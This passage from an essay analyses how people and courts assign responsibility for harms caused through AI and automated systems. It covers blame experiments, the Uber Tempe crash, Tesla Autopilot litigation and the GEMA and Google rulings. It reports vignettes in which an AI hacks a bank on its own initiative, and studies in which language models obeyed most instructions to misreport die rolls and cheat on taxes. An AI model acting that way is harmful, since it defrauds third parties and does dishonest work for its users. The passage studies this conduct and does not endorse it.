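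The last two columns show that participants blamed Henry about as much for telling the AI to make money as for telling it about his plans. This suggests that a vague instruction adds nothing to the blame a user gets for talking to the machine at all, but with only fifty-odd people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

### Why the but-for test doesn't explain the blame

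When Henry explicitly ordered the hack, participants blamed him about 40 points more than the AI, yet their but-for ratings of the two did not differ significantly. They seem to have understood that the hack needed both Henry's order and the AI's work. This is the most important result for counterfactual accounts of responsibility, because it means people don't simply work out blame from the but-for test.

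Robust tracking control explains part of the pattern. A capable and obedient AI would carry out an order to hack the bank in nearly every similar situation, whereas "generate money quickly" might in some of them produce a list of freelance jobs instead. Henry therefore has more control over the hacking when he asks for it, and participants blamed him more (86.7 versus 49.7). Robust tracking control doesn't explain why they blamed the AI much less for obeying than for hacking on its own initiative. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the obedient AI as a tool with little autonomy.

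Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, had already proposed that intuitive judgments of responsibility depend on more than whether someone made a difference. Their model adds "criticality", how important a person seems for the outcome before anyone has acted. Criticality doesn't help much here, because the AI was surely at least as critical as Henry, who had no apparent way of breaking into the bank himself.

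A simpler explanation is that Henry wanted a crime committed. Carro and Lagnado call him "a malicious user" when he specifies the hacking but not when he sets only the goal, so his motives get worse as his instruction gets more specific. Malice made Random Killing hard to interpret for the same reason. A cleaner experiment would have Henry name a method he reasonably believes to be legal, such as transferring money from accounts he thinks are his own. If people still blamed him much more than the AI, the wording of the instruction would matter in its own right.

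### When the machine gives the orders

In their third experiment, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the instruction and Henry do the hacking. In these stories, the money was for the AI's own political campaign. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87.1 and the AI's at 57.3. Henry had received almost the same rating when he gave that order to the AI. When the AI told him only to generate money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, his blame rose to 93.9 and the AI's fell to 25.9. Henry had received 49.7 when he gave the AI the same vague instruction.

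People therefore seem to blame a human more than an AI for an equally vague instruction. But the swap changes who receives the instruction as well as who gives it. Anyone who asks an adult to make money can normally rely on him not to rob a bank. A user can't rely on a machine to the same extent, and that alone might justify blaming the user more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a version in which one human instructs another.

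In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied a different crime, in which both the instigator and the attacker were human. Adam hires a man to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. The 90 participants in the first study rated the attacker as more causally responsible than Adam (89.9 against 75.0) and slightly more blameworthy (91.0 against 83.4). The difference in blame was not significant in a second study, but it was significant when Cheung and colleagues combined the two samples.

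Adam's 83 is close to the 87 that Henry received for ordering the hack. The ratings of whoever obeyed differed much more, at 91 for the hired attacker and 47 for the AI. Although a killing and a bank theft aren't strictly comparable, this suggests that people don't blame an instigator less for using a machine, but do blame the machine less than they would blame a human accomplice.

Participants also held Adam responsible when the link between his order and the death was weaker. In one version, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down the stairs. Participants rated both men as less causally responsible and less deserving of punishment in this version, but average responsibility ratings stayed above 75.

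### Adding a developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added the company that built the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the company had discovered during testing that the AI could plan attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Henry sets only the goal, the company had skipped tests that might have revealed the problem. Henry goes grocery shopping while the AI works in this version. The table gives the average ratings from 159 participants.

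| | Hacking specified: Henry | The AI | Developer | Only the goal: Henry | The AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Foreseeability | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Likelihood of the hack without them | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

When Henry ordered the hacking, participants blamed him most, even though they thought it would probably have happened without him. His but-for rating was about 35 points higher than the 24 he received in the second experiment, where the story had no developer, but his blame rating differed by less than one point. Participants may have reasoned that somebody else would eventually have misused a machine released in that state. If so, they didn't treat this as an excuse, and it isn't one under Beckers's definition.

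When Henry set only the goal, the developer got more blame than either Henry or the AI. Carro and Lagnado found that, compared with the second experiment, adding the developer lowered Henry's ratings for causality, blame and foreseeability but left the AI's about the same. The drop in Henry's ratings is surprising, since the new story also had him leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised them.

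The comparison is imperfect, though, because the participants were about eight years older on average and the new story left out Henry's political campaign. The first experiment also left out the campaign, and Henry's blame rating there was 45. The drop from 45 to 36.4 is small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. The fall in foreseeability, from 38.1 to 25.1, is harder to dismiss. People may well think a user has less reason to expect trouble when a company was supposed to have tested the product.

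### Splitting the machine in two

In the fifth experiment, again with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Henry had specified only a goal, participants gave the tool 79.3 for blame, the language model 69.9 and Henry 28.2. When he had ordered the hacking, they gave him 92.9 and the two components just under 50 each.

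Henry's rating of 28.2 for setting only the goal is well below the 49.7 he received in the second experiment and the 45 in the first, although neither his actions nor the machine's changed between experiments. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so they could blame another component without taking blame away from Henry.

Ben's degree of responsibility also fell when his sister gave her own agent the same instruction, but she added a second cause. Here the same cause is only described in more detail. A user's lawyer could help their client by describing the machine as several components, but a jury that blamed the user less for that reason would be making a mistake.

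### Lying about die rolls

Henry is fictional and may never have imagined a crime, but in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave real people a reason to leave something unsaid. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a person who falsely reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents instead of 35.

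The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to leave the reporting to a machine, using one of three interfaces:

- Explicit rules: for each possible roll, the participant states which number the machine should report.
- Training data: the participant picks one of three sets of examples, in which the reports are accurate, sometimes inflated or always six.
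- A goal: the participant sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second study, 801 people did nearly the same task, but those with an interface could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were very similar. In a third study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
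|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% |
| Training data | about 50% |
| A goal on a dial | about 15% |
| Ordinary language | about 75% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a dial lets them get a dishonest result without spelling out a lie. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even among people who had to write out every false report as a rule. The researchers hadn't expected this drop.

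The figure for the dial may also exaggerate the effect. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who turned the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent observed. Indifference can't explain the whole result, because the training data and the dial also increased full cheating relative to partial cheating. Still, some participants may have chosen a middle position because it looked moderate, which isn't quite the same as deciding to lie.

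By their writers' own account, 75 per cent of the instructions were honest, even though ordinary language leaves room for hints. Independent readers, however, classed 40 per cent of the instructions as requests to cheat. In the die-roll task, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other humans.

### Would a human have refused?

Köbis and colleagues then passed the written instructions on to 975 people and to language models. They paid the human agents up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. They later ran a similar experiment on tax, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in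 the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

By Himmelreich's condition, this difference gives people who ask a machine to lie more control over the lie, and less excuse for it, than people who ask a human. If most human agents refuse to lie, the instruction "report a six every time" often fails to produce the lie, much as a President's order fails if an officer won't turn the key. An obedient machine follows the instruction almost every time.

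The developer and the provider also have some influence. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings against dishonesty, placed either in the provider's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message. The most effective was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed in the user's message. Three of the four models still usually cheated in the die-roll task under every other warning. A user who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition, so someone else would have to foresee the particular form of cheating and forbid it automatically.

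### Less responsible, or only less uncomfortable?

In the die-roll task, participants who use the dial have very little excuse. The rolls have already happened, so the only way to increase the profit is to misreport them. A participant who sets the dial to "maximize profit" has asked for lies just as surely as one who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6". Participants who instruct the machine through training data don't have much of an excuse either, because a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what a machine trained on each set would do.

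The middle positions of the dial are a harmless version of Random Killing. The machine changed rolls at random until it reached a target total between 35 and 60. The user controlled roughly how much the machine misreported but not which rolls it changed, and nobody would excuse the user for lacking that control.

Henry's vague instruction gives him a better excuse, since there are many legal ways to make money. If he had no reason to suspect that the AI would break the law, he can explain what he asked for and why, and he deserves little blame. If he knew that it had committed fraud for other users, giving the same instruction would be reckless. So a vague instruction reduces the user's responsibility only when the machine has an acceptable way to carry it out and the user could reasonably expect the machine to choose it.

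Many users will be somewhere in between. Suppose Ben suspected the agent would cancel his mother's alarm, and wrote "cut my bills" because he would have been ashamed to write "cancel the alarm". He should get no credit for choosing the vaguer words. He kept quiet about a danger he had noticed, which looks worse than overlooking it.

People seem to consider what the instigator wanted when they judge him. In a third study, Cheung and colleagues varied whether Adam and the man he hired intended Veronica to die. Participants judged Adam more leniently if he hadn't intended it, whatever the attacker intended, but they didn't judge the attacker more leniently for lacking that intent.

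It is still unclear whether people who use the dial feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but could not clearly interpret the answers. Their explanation fits how people behaved, but they didn't observe the feelings it depends on.

People use human agents, as well as machines, to avoid awkward choices. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents to divide money with a stranger for them, and tended to pick those who would give away the least. The paper's own results show that delegation can also make people more cooperative.

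### What ratings can and can't establish

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the means. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame anyone. They never denied that people would do it, and a survey can't show that it is fair. Participants also gave the AI a blame rating of around 70 when it chose the means, but Sparrow would say that an AI can't bear blame.

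Surveys are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about "our" intuitions. Carro and Lagnado, for example, have good evidence that most people don't use the word "blame" in a way that simply follows the but-for test. It is less clear what participants meant when they blamed a machine. *A Difference-Making Framework* points out that psychologists often treat responsibility as a single concept. Some participants may have thought the AI deserved punishment, and others may have blamed it as one blames faulty brakes.

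Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested whether blaming an AI is just another way of blaming the company behind it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault in stories among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

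If jurors who blamed the AI had meant to blame the company, the company should have received the AI's whole share. In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had faulted the AI, some of that share went to the user or the victim instead. Some jurors had simply scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, and after allowing for this, the figure was 27 per cent. One juror had assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30.

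Judgments of responsibility also depend on the situation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described mistakes by two-member teams handling bank loans. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that team member. These stories left open who had made the mistake, whereas Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided to hack the bank. In both cases, people seem to ask who was free to act differently, and to assume it was the human when they have no other information.

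However, ratings of responsibility don't always depend on how much control people have. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one possible action. Their ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility stayed the same however few options they had, even when a single option left them no real choice.

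Blame ratings varied much less across experiments for explicit instructions than for vague ones. When Henry ordered the hacking, his average blame was between 86.7 and 92.9 in all three experiments that included this version. When he set only the goal, it ranged from 28.2 to 49.7, depending on who else was in the story and how Carro and Lagnado described the machine. Participants also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points each time, so an average of 45 doesn't mean that people agree that such a user is moderately to blame.

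All these participants were volunteers from online panels, mostly in Britain and the United States, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree. Carro and Lagnado tested only one crime. Their participants knew exactly what Henry had typed and what the AI had decided on its own. Courts usually have to work this out from logs and conflicting testimony.

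## The test car that misread a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's computers logged how they classified her and the path they predicted for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published this record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB looks for causes, and its rules forbid it to assign fault or liability.

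The car was a Volvo SUV with driving software that Uber was still developing. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had started the software with a knob and a button, but Uber had chosen the route, so both of them had instructed the car.

### Nine readings in five seconds

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

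| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along that lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
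| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along that lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, that goal was usually to follow the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, none with a history of moving sideways.

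The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass Herzberg on the right. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases because the company was worried about false alarms. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator, Vasquez, took over, but it gave her no warning. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software was programmed to sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came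 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

### What the instruction explains

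The instruction "Drive this route" passes the but-for test, since Herzberg would have crossed safely if nobody had sent the car out. But it explains almost nothing about the collision. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's crash records contain no earlier collision with a pedestrian. Because the instruction nearly always led to an uneventful drive, whoever gave it controlled only whether people in Tempe were exposed to a risk, and lacked robust tracking control over Herzberg's death.

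The car's output depended on its instruction, its model of the world and its observations. Uber later came close to changing only the model when it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, using the same surroundings and positions for Herzberg. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, and it allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. It classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car braked in time. Uber was testing its own product on an accident it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. But it suggests that the same instruction would have been harmless with a better model.

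### Three ways she might have lived

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

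Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk with the system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real Volvo and a crash dummy pushing a bicycle.

Removing the one-second delay alone might not have prevented the collision. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the braking force that police measured on that road, 0.92 g, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so it could barely have stopped in time if the brakes had responded instantly. But Uber's software could brake at no more than 0.71 g and had to build up braking gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with those limits,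 the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph even without the delay. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up.

The effect of better supervision is harder to judge. Until late 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the videos, but the checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in under a year. On her first lap, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. After the crash Uber installed a system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. That system would have warned Vasquez and a supervisor more than 20 minutes before Herzberg stepped into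 the road.

Both Vasquez and Uber could foresee the danger. Vasquez had trained with dummies that imitated people crossing in unexpected places, and operators regularly encountered such people. Uber should also have foreseen that its operators would stop paying attention. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the system fails less often. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that relies on human vigilance to compensate for unfinished software has to plan for lapses in attention, just as it has to plan for brakes wearing out.

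Herzberg died only because all these safeguards failed together. On a simple model, each failure therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. So does Herzberg's decision to cross there, which broke Arizona law and which the NTSB thought might be due to the methamphetamine in her blood. Few people would consider her as responsible as Uber. She mainly endangered herself, whereas Uber and Vasquez had each taken on a duty to protect people like her.

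### The criminal cases

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to review the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The NTSB finished its report eight months later. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020.

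In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that putting her in the car alone had made an accident a matter of time. Her lawyers also said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television show played on another phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no such activity.

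Her conviction is easy enough to defend, because she knew what her job was and could have done it. It is harder to accept that no criminal court examined Uber's decisions. Each may have had a technical or commercial reason, but together they meant that only a distracted employee could stop the car. Polk may have had good legal grounds for not prosecuting Uber, since it is difficult to prove a company guilty of a crime, but her letter doesn't give them.

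In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame for crashes. They described cars with two drivers, each either a human or a machine, in which the second driver could override the first. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly intervened. Participants then blamed the second driver more, whether human or machine. In other stories, the first driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. When a human and a machine shared the car and both erred in this way, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash is a case of this second kind. Awad and colleagues feared that this tendency would make juries too lenient towards faulty cars.

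Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, later found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for mistakes, even in situations that would be harder for the car. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. These results are compatible with the earlier one because the studies made different comparisons. People may be stricter with a machine than with a human who makes the same mistake, and still put most of the blame on a human who was there to catch the machine's mistake and didn't.

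### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide fault for a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

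On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. McGee's share was 67 per cent, according to *Tesla on Trial*, a website that follows lawsuits against the company. The jury put the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, and Tesla's share was about 42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the split as 19.5 million to Benavides's estate and 23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes almost twice the victims' total losses.

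The victims' case rested on counterfactuals much like those in Tempe. They argued that the car should have had three features:

- a restriction that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one;
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

One of Florida's tests for a defective product asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This adds a standard of care to the but-for test, because a design that could prevent a crash may still be unreasonable to demand. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla rely on this standard to argue that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness, that buyers didn't expect these features, and that braking for more obstacles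 would have caused more false alarms and rear-end collisions.

The argument is strongest for automatic braking, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and few drivers want a car that overrules them. It is weaker for the other two features. In 2018, Uber's test cars could already drive themselves only on mapped routes, and they had a camera facing the operator, even if nobody was watching. But Uber didn't sell these cars to the public. A restriction on Autopilot also might not have saved Benavides, since McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. Anyone who claims it would have saved him has to argue that McGee felt safe reaching for his phone because he trusted Autopilot.

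In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. This argument is weak when the alleged defect is that the car did too little about careless drivers, although a driver's carelessness can break the causal chain in some cases. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes how the court had largely rejected the argument before the trial. The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla, but the person suing in that case was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness doesn't weaken their claim the way a driver's own carelessness weakens his.

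Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be roughly 128 million dollars. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

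### Settling it in advance

Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to keep watching the road, but Britain has legislated for cars whose occupants don't have to. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in an authorised self-driving vehicle and could take control of it, but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible instead.

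The protection doesn't extend to offences such as being drunk in charge of the car, because under the Act the way a car is driven includes its signals and lights but not the driver's condition or qualifications. People can also lose the protection if they take back control and then drive less well than a careful and competent driver would. Vasquez would presumably not have qualified for it, because a car that relies on a human to catch its mistakes isn't ready for authorisation.

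A separate 2018 law, in force since April 2021, governs compensation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers pay victims directly when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A victim like Angulo could therefore receive compensation without first proving that the software was defective.

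The 2024 Act is only partly in force. Most of its rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The official text marks the user-in-charge's immunity as "prospective" (not yet in force), and Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as yet to come in September 2026.

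The immunity covers criminal offences but does not settle whether the occupant is morally responsible. Like the driver with epilepsy, the occupant knowingly exposes other people to a risk. But that driver has good reason not to drive, whereas the British user-in-charge has an official assurance that the car can drive without supervision. If such a car kills someone, its occupant can point to that assurance, and the company that built the car and the officials who authorised it would have more to explain than the occupant.

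## Song lyrics and false search summaries: whose act is a chatbot's answer?

Britain's Parliament decided in advance who is responsible for what a self-driving car does, but courts have had to decide who is responsible for chatbots' answers case by case, mostly under laws older than the technology. In November 2025, a Munich court had to decide whether the lyrics of nine German songs had been copied by the company that runs ChatGPT or by the users who asked it for them.

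GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two companies in the OpenAI group. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of 'Atemlos'?" and "What is the chorus?", with web search off. The outputs contained recognisable lyrics from all nine songs. Some were mostly right, and others mixed real lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT produced the chorus word for word but made up the first verse.

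In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court I, OpenAI argued that only the user makes the copy, because the prompt sets the machine going and largely determines the output. It said that the operator of such a model can't know in advance what the model will generate. It also accused GEMA's lawyers of provoking the outputs by trying their prompts several times and setting up some of the chatbots as "experts on song lyrics". OpenAI thus attributed the choice to the user, whereas in most of the cases so far the user could attribute it to the machine.

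### Three infringements and one prompt

The court found three infringements, only one of which depended on a prompt. Training had left the lyrics in the model's parameters in a form that simple questions could retrieve, and the court counted this as a copy. OpenAI had also made the lyrics available to the public, which requires only that people can call them up, whether or not anyone does. Both infringements would have existed even if nobody had ever asked ChatGPT about "Atemlos", so the user's instruction was not a but-for cause of either.

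The third infringement was the copy that appears on the user's screen and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers, which wouldn't exist without the prompt. For this kind of copying, German courts borrow the criminal-law concept of *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. LG München I held that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, had selected the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for the models' architecture and for what they had memorised. The court accepted that a user might take over control by provoking an output, but a simple prompt merely triggers the copying, which isn't enough to make the user the one who copies.

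The court distinguished ChatGPT from online services that record radio programmes. German law treats the user of such a service as the maker of the copy because the service only supplies the recording equipment, whereas OpenAI had also shaped the content.

This notion of control differs from Himmelreich's, and by his condition the user may have control too. If asking for the chorus of "36 Grad" nearly always produces it, and it never appears unless someone asks, the user has robust tracking control over the output. GEMA claimed that the models often reproduced memorised text with a probability close to 100 per cent, though OpenAI denied that the outputs were consistent. The court also said that GEMA's prompts had not prescribed any content, which is hard to accept, since they named the song. Anna is responsible for paying the plumber because she specified the payment, and someone who asks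 for a particular chorus has specified the output just as clearly.

A better reason for not holding the user responsible is how little they could be expected to know. Wanting to read a song's lyrics is harmless, and someone who asks a company that advertises with the words "Get answers" can reasonably assume that it has the right to provide them. The court found that OpenAI, by contrast, had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data. Like the commander who sends out a patrolling drone, it could foresee the kind of result, even though it couldn't predict which song a user would ask about.

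### Changing the model and changing the prompt

To show that users can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle of thirteen questions, each with a one-word answer. The answers include 36 (six times six), Neuer (the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper of the German team that won the 2014 World Cup, and also German for "new") and BIS (the abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, and also German for "until"). Together, the answers mix phrases from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court agreed that users can provoke outputs, but thought GEMA's plain questions were nothing like this riddle.

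The comparison suggests a counterfactual test, though the court didn't put it this way. The test first keeps the prompt the same and replaces the model with an equally capable one that wasn't trained on the lyrics. It then keeps the original model and changes the prompt slightly. The judgment records what OpenAI's model produced, but the outputs in the other two columns are predictions.

| Prompt | OpenAI's model | A model that never saw the lyrics | OpenAI's model, with the prompt changed slightly |
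|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the chorus of '36 Grad'?" | The chorus | A refusal or an invented chorus | Still the chorus |
| The thirteen-question riddle | Phrases from both songs | Probably the same phrases | Different words |

GEMA's lawyers also obtained lyrics by first asking for a song's guitar chords, so the wording of their questions seems to have mattered little. In the riddle, every question affects the output, so asking for six times seven would change the 36 to 42. The words of the song come from the model in GEMA's case and from the prompt in the riddle. The but-for test does not distinguish the two cases, because OpenAI's model would have produced neither output without a prompt.

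The comparison also answers OpenAI's complaint about the "experts on song lyrics". Telling a model that it knows every lyric doesn't teach it any.

The test of where the words came from works less well when a user defeats a safeguard. Suppose OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for lyrics, and a user got them anyway with an elaborate trick. The model could produce the lyrics only because it was trained on them, so by this test the copy is OpenAI's, even though the user plainly provoked it. In such a case, the source of the words seems to matter less than what OpenAI and the user each did about a known danger.

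A provider's precautions can greatly reduce how much memorised text a model outputs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes an American lawsuit against Meta, which had trained its models not to output such text. Even with prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books, an expert could not get any model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from them. The court used this finding to assess the harm to the market for the books, and did not consider who the copier was.

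The Munich judgment isn't final. Förster (2026) and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* both describe an appeal as pending, and in July 2026 the official copy of the judgment still gave no date for a decision. If the judgment stands, OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose how much it used them and what it earned, and pay damages.

The ruling covers only the copies that OpenAI's own system makes. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA also wants licence fees for what users do with the outputs, such as publishing them. When a user posts the lyrics on a website, nobody could attribute that act to ChatGPT.

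### A question about a scam

LG München I (2026) is an injunction against Google from another chamber of the same court, dated 28 May 2026. Two publishing companies in Munich had complained about false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI generates for some searches. When someone searched for the company name "Verlagshaus24" together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), the overview began with "Yes" and described the business as dishonest, with claims that it lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that had never taken place, and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. Google's system had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

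The question wasn't neutral, because it contained the word "scam", as TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes. That seems a weak reason to hold the user partly responsible for the answer, because people often search for a company's name together with "scam" to find out whether they can trust it. An accurate overview would have told them that the accusations concerned somebody else. Google's autocomplete had also suggested the word to anyone who typed the company's name, so part of the instruction came from Google.

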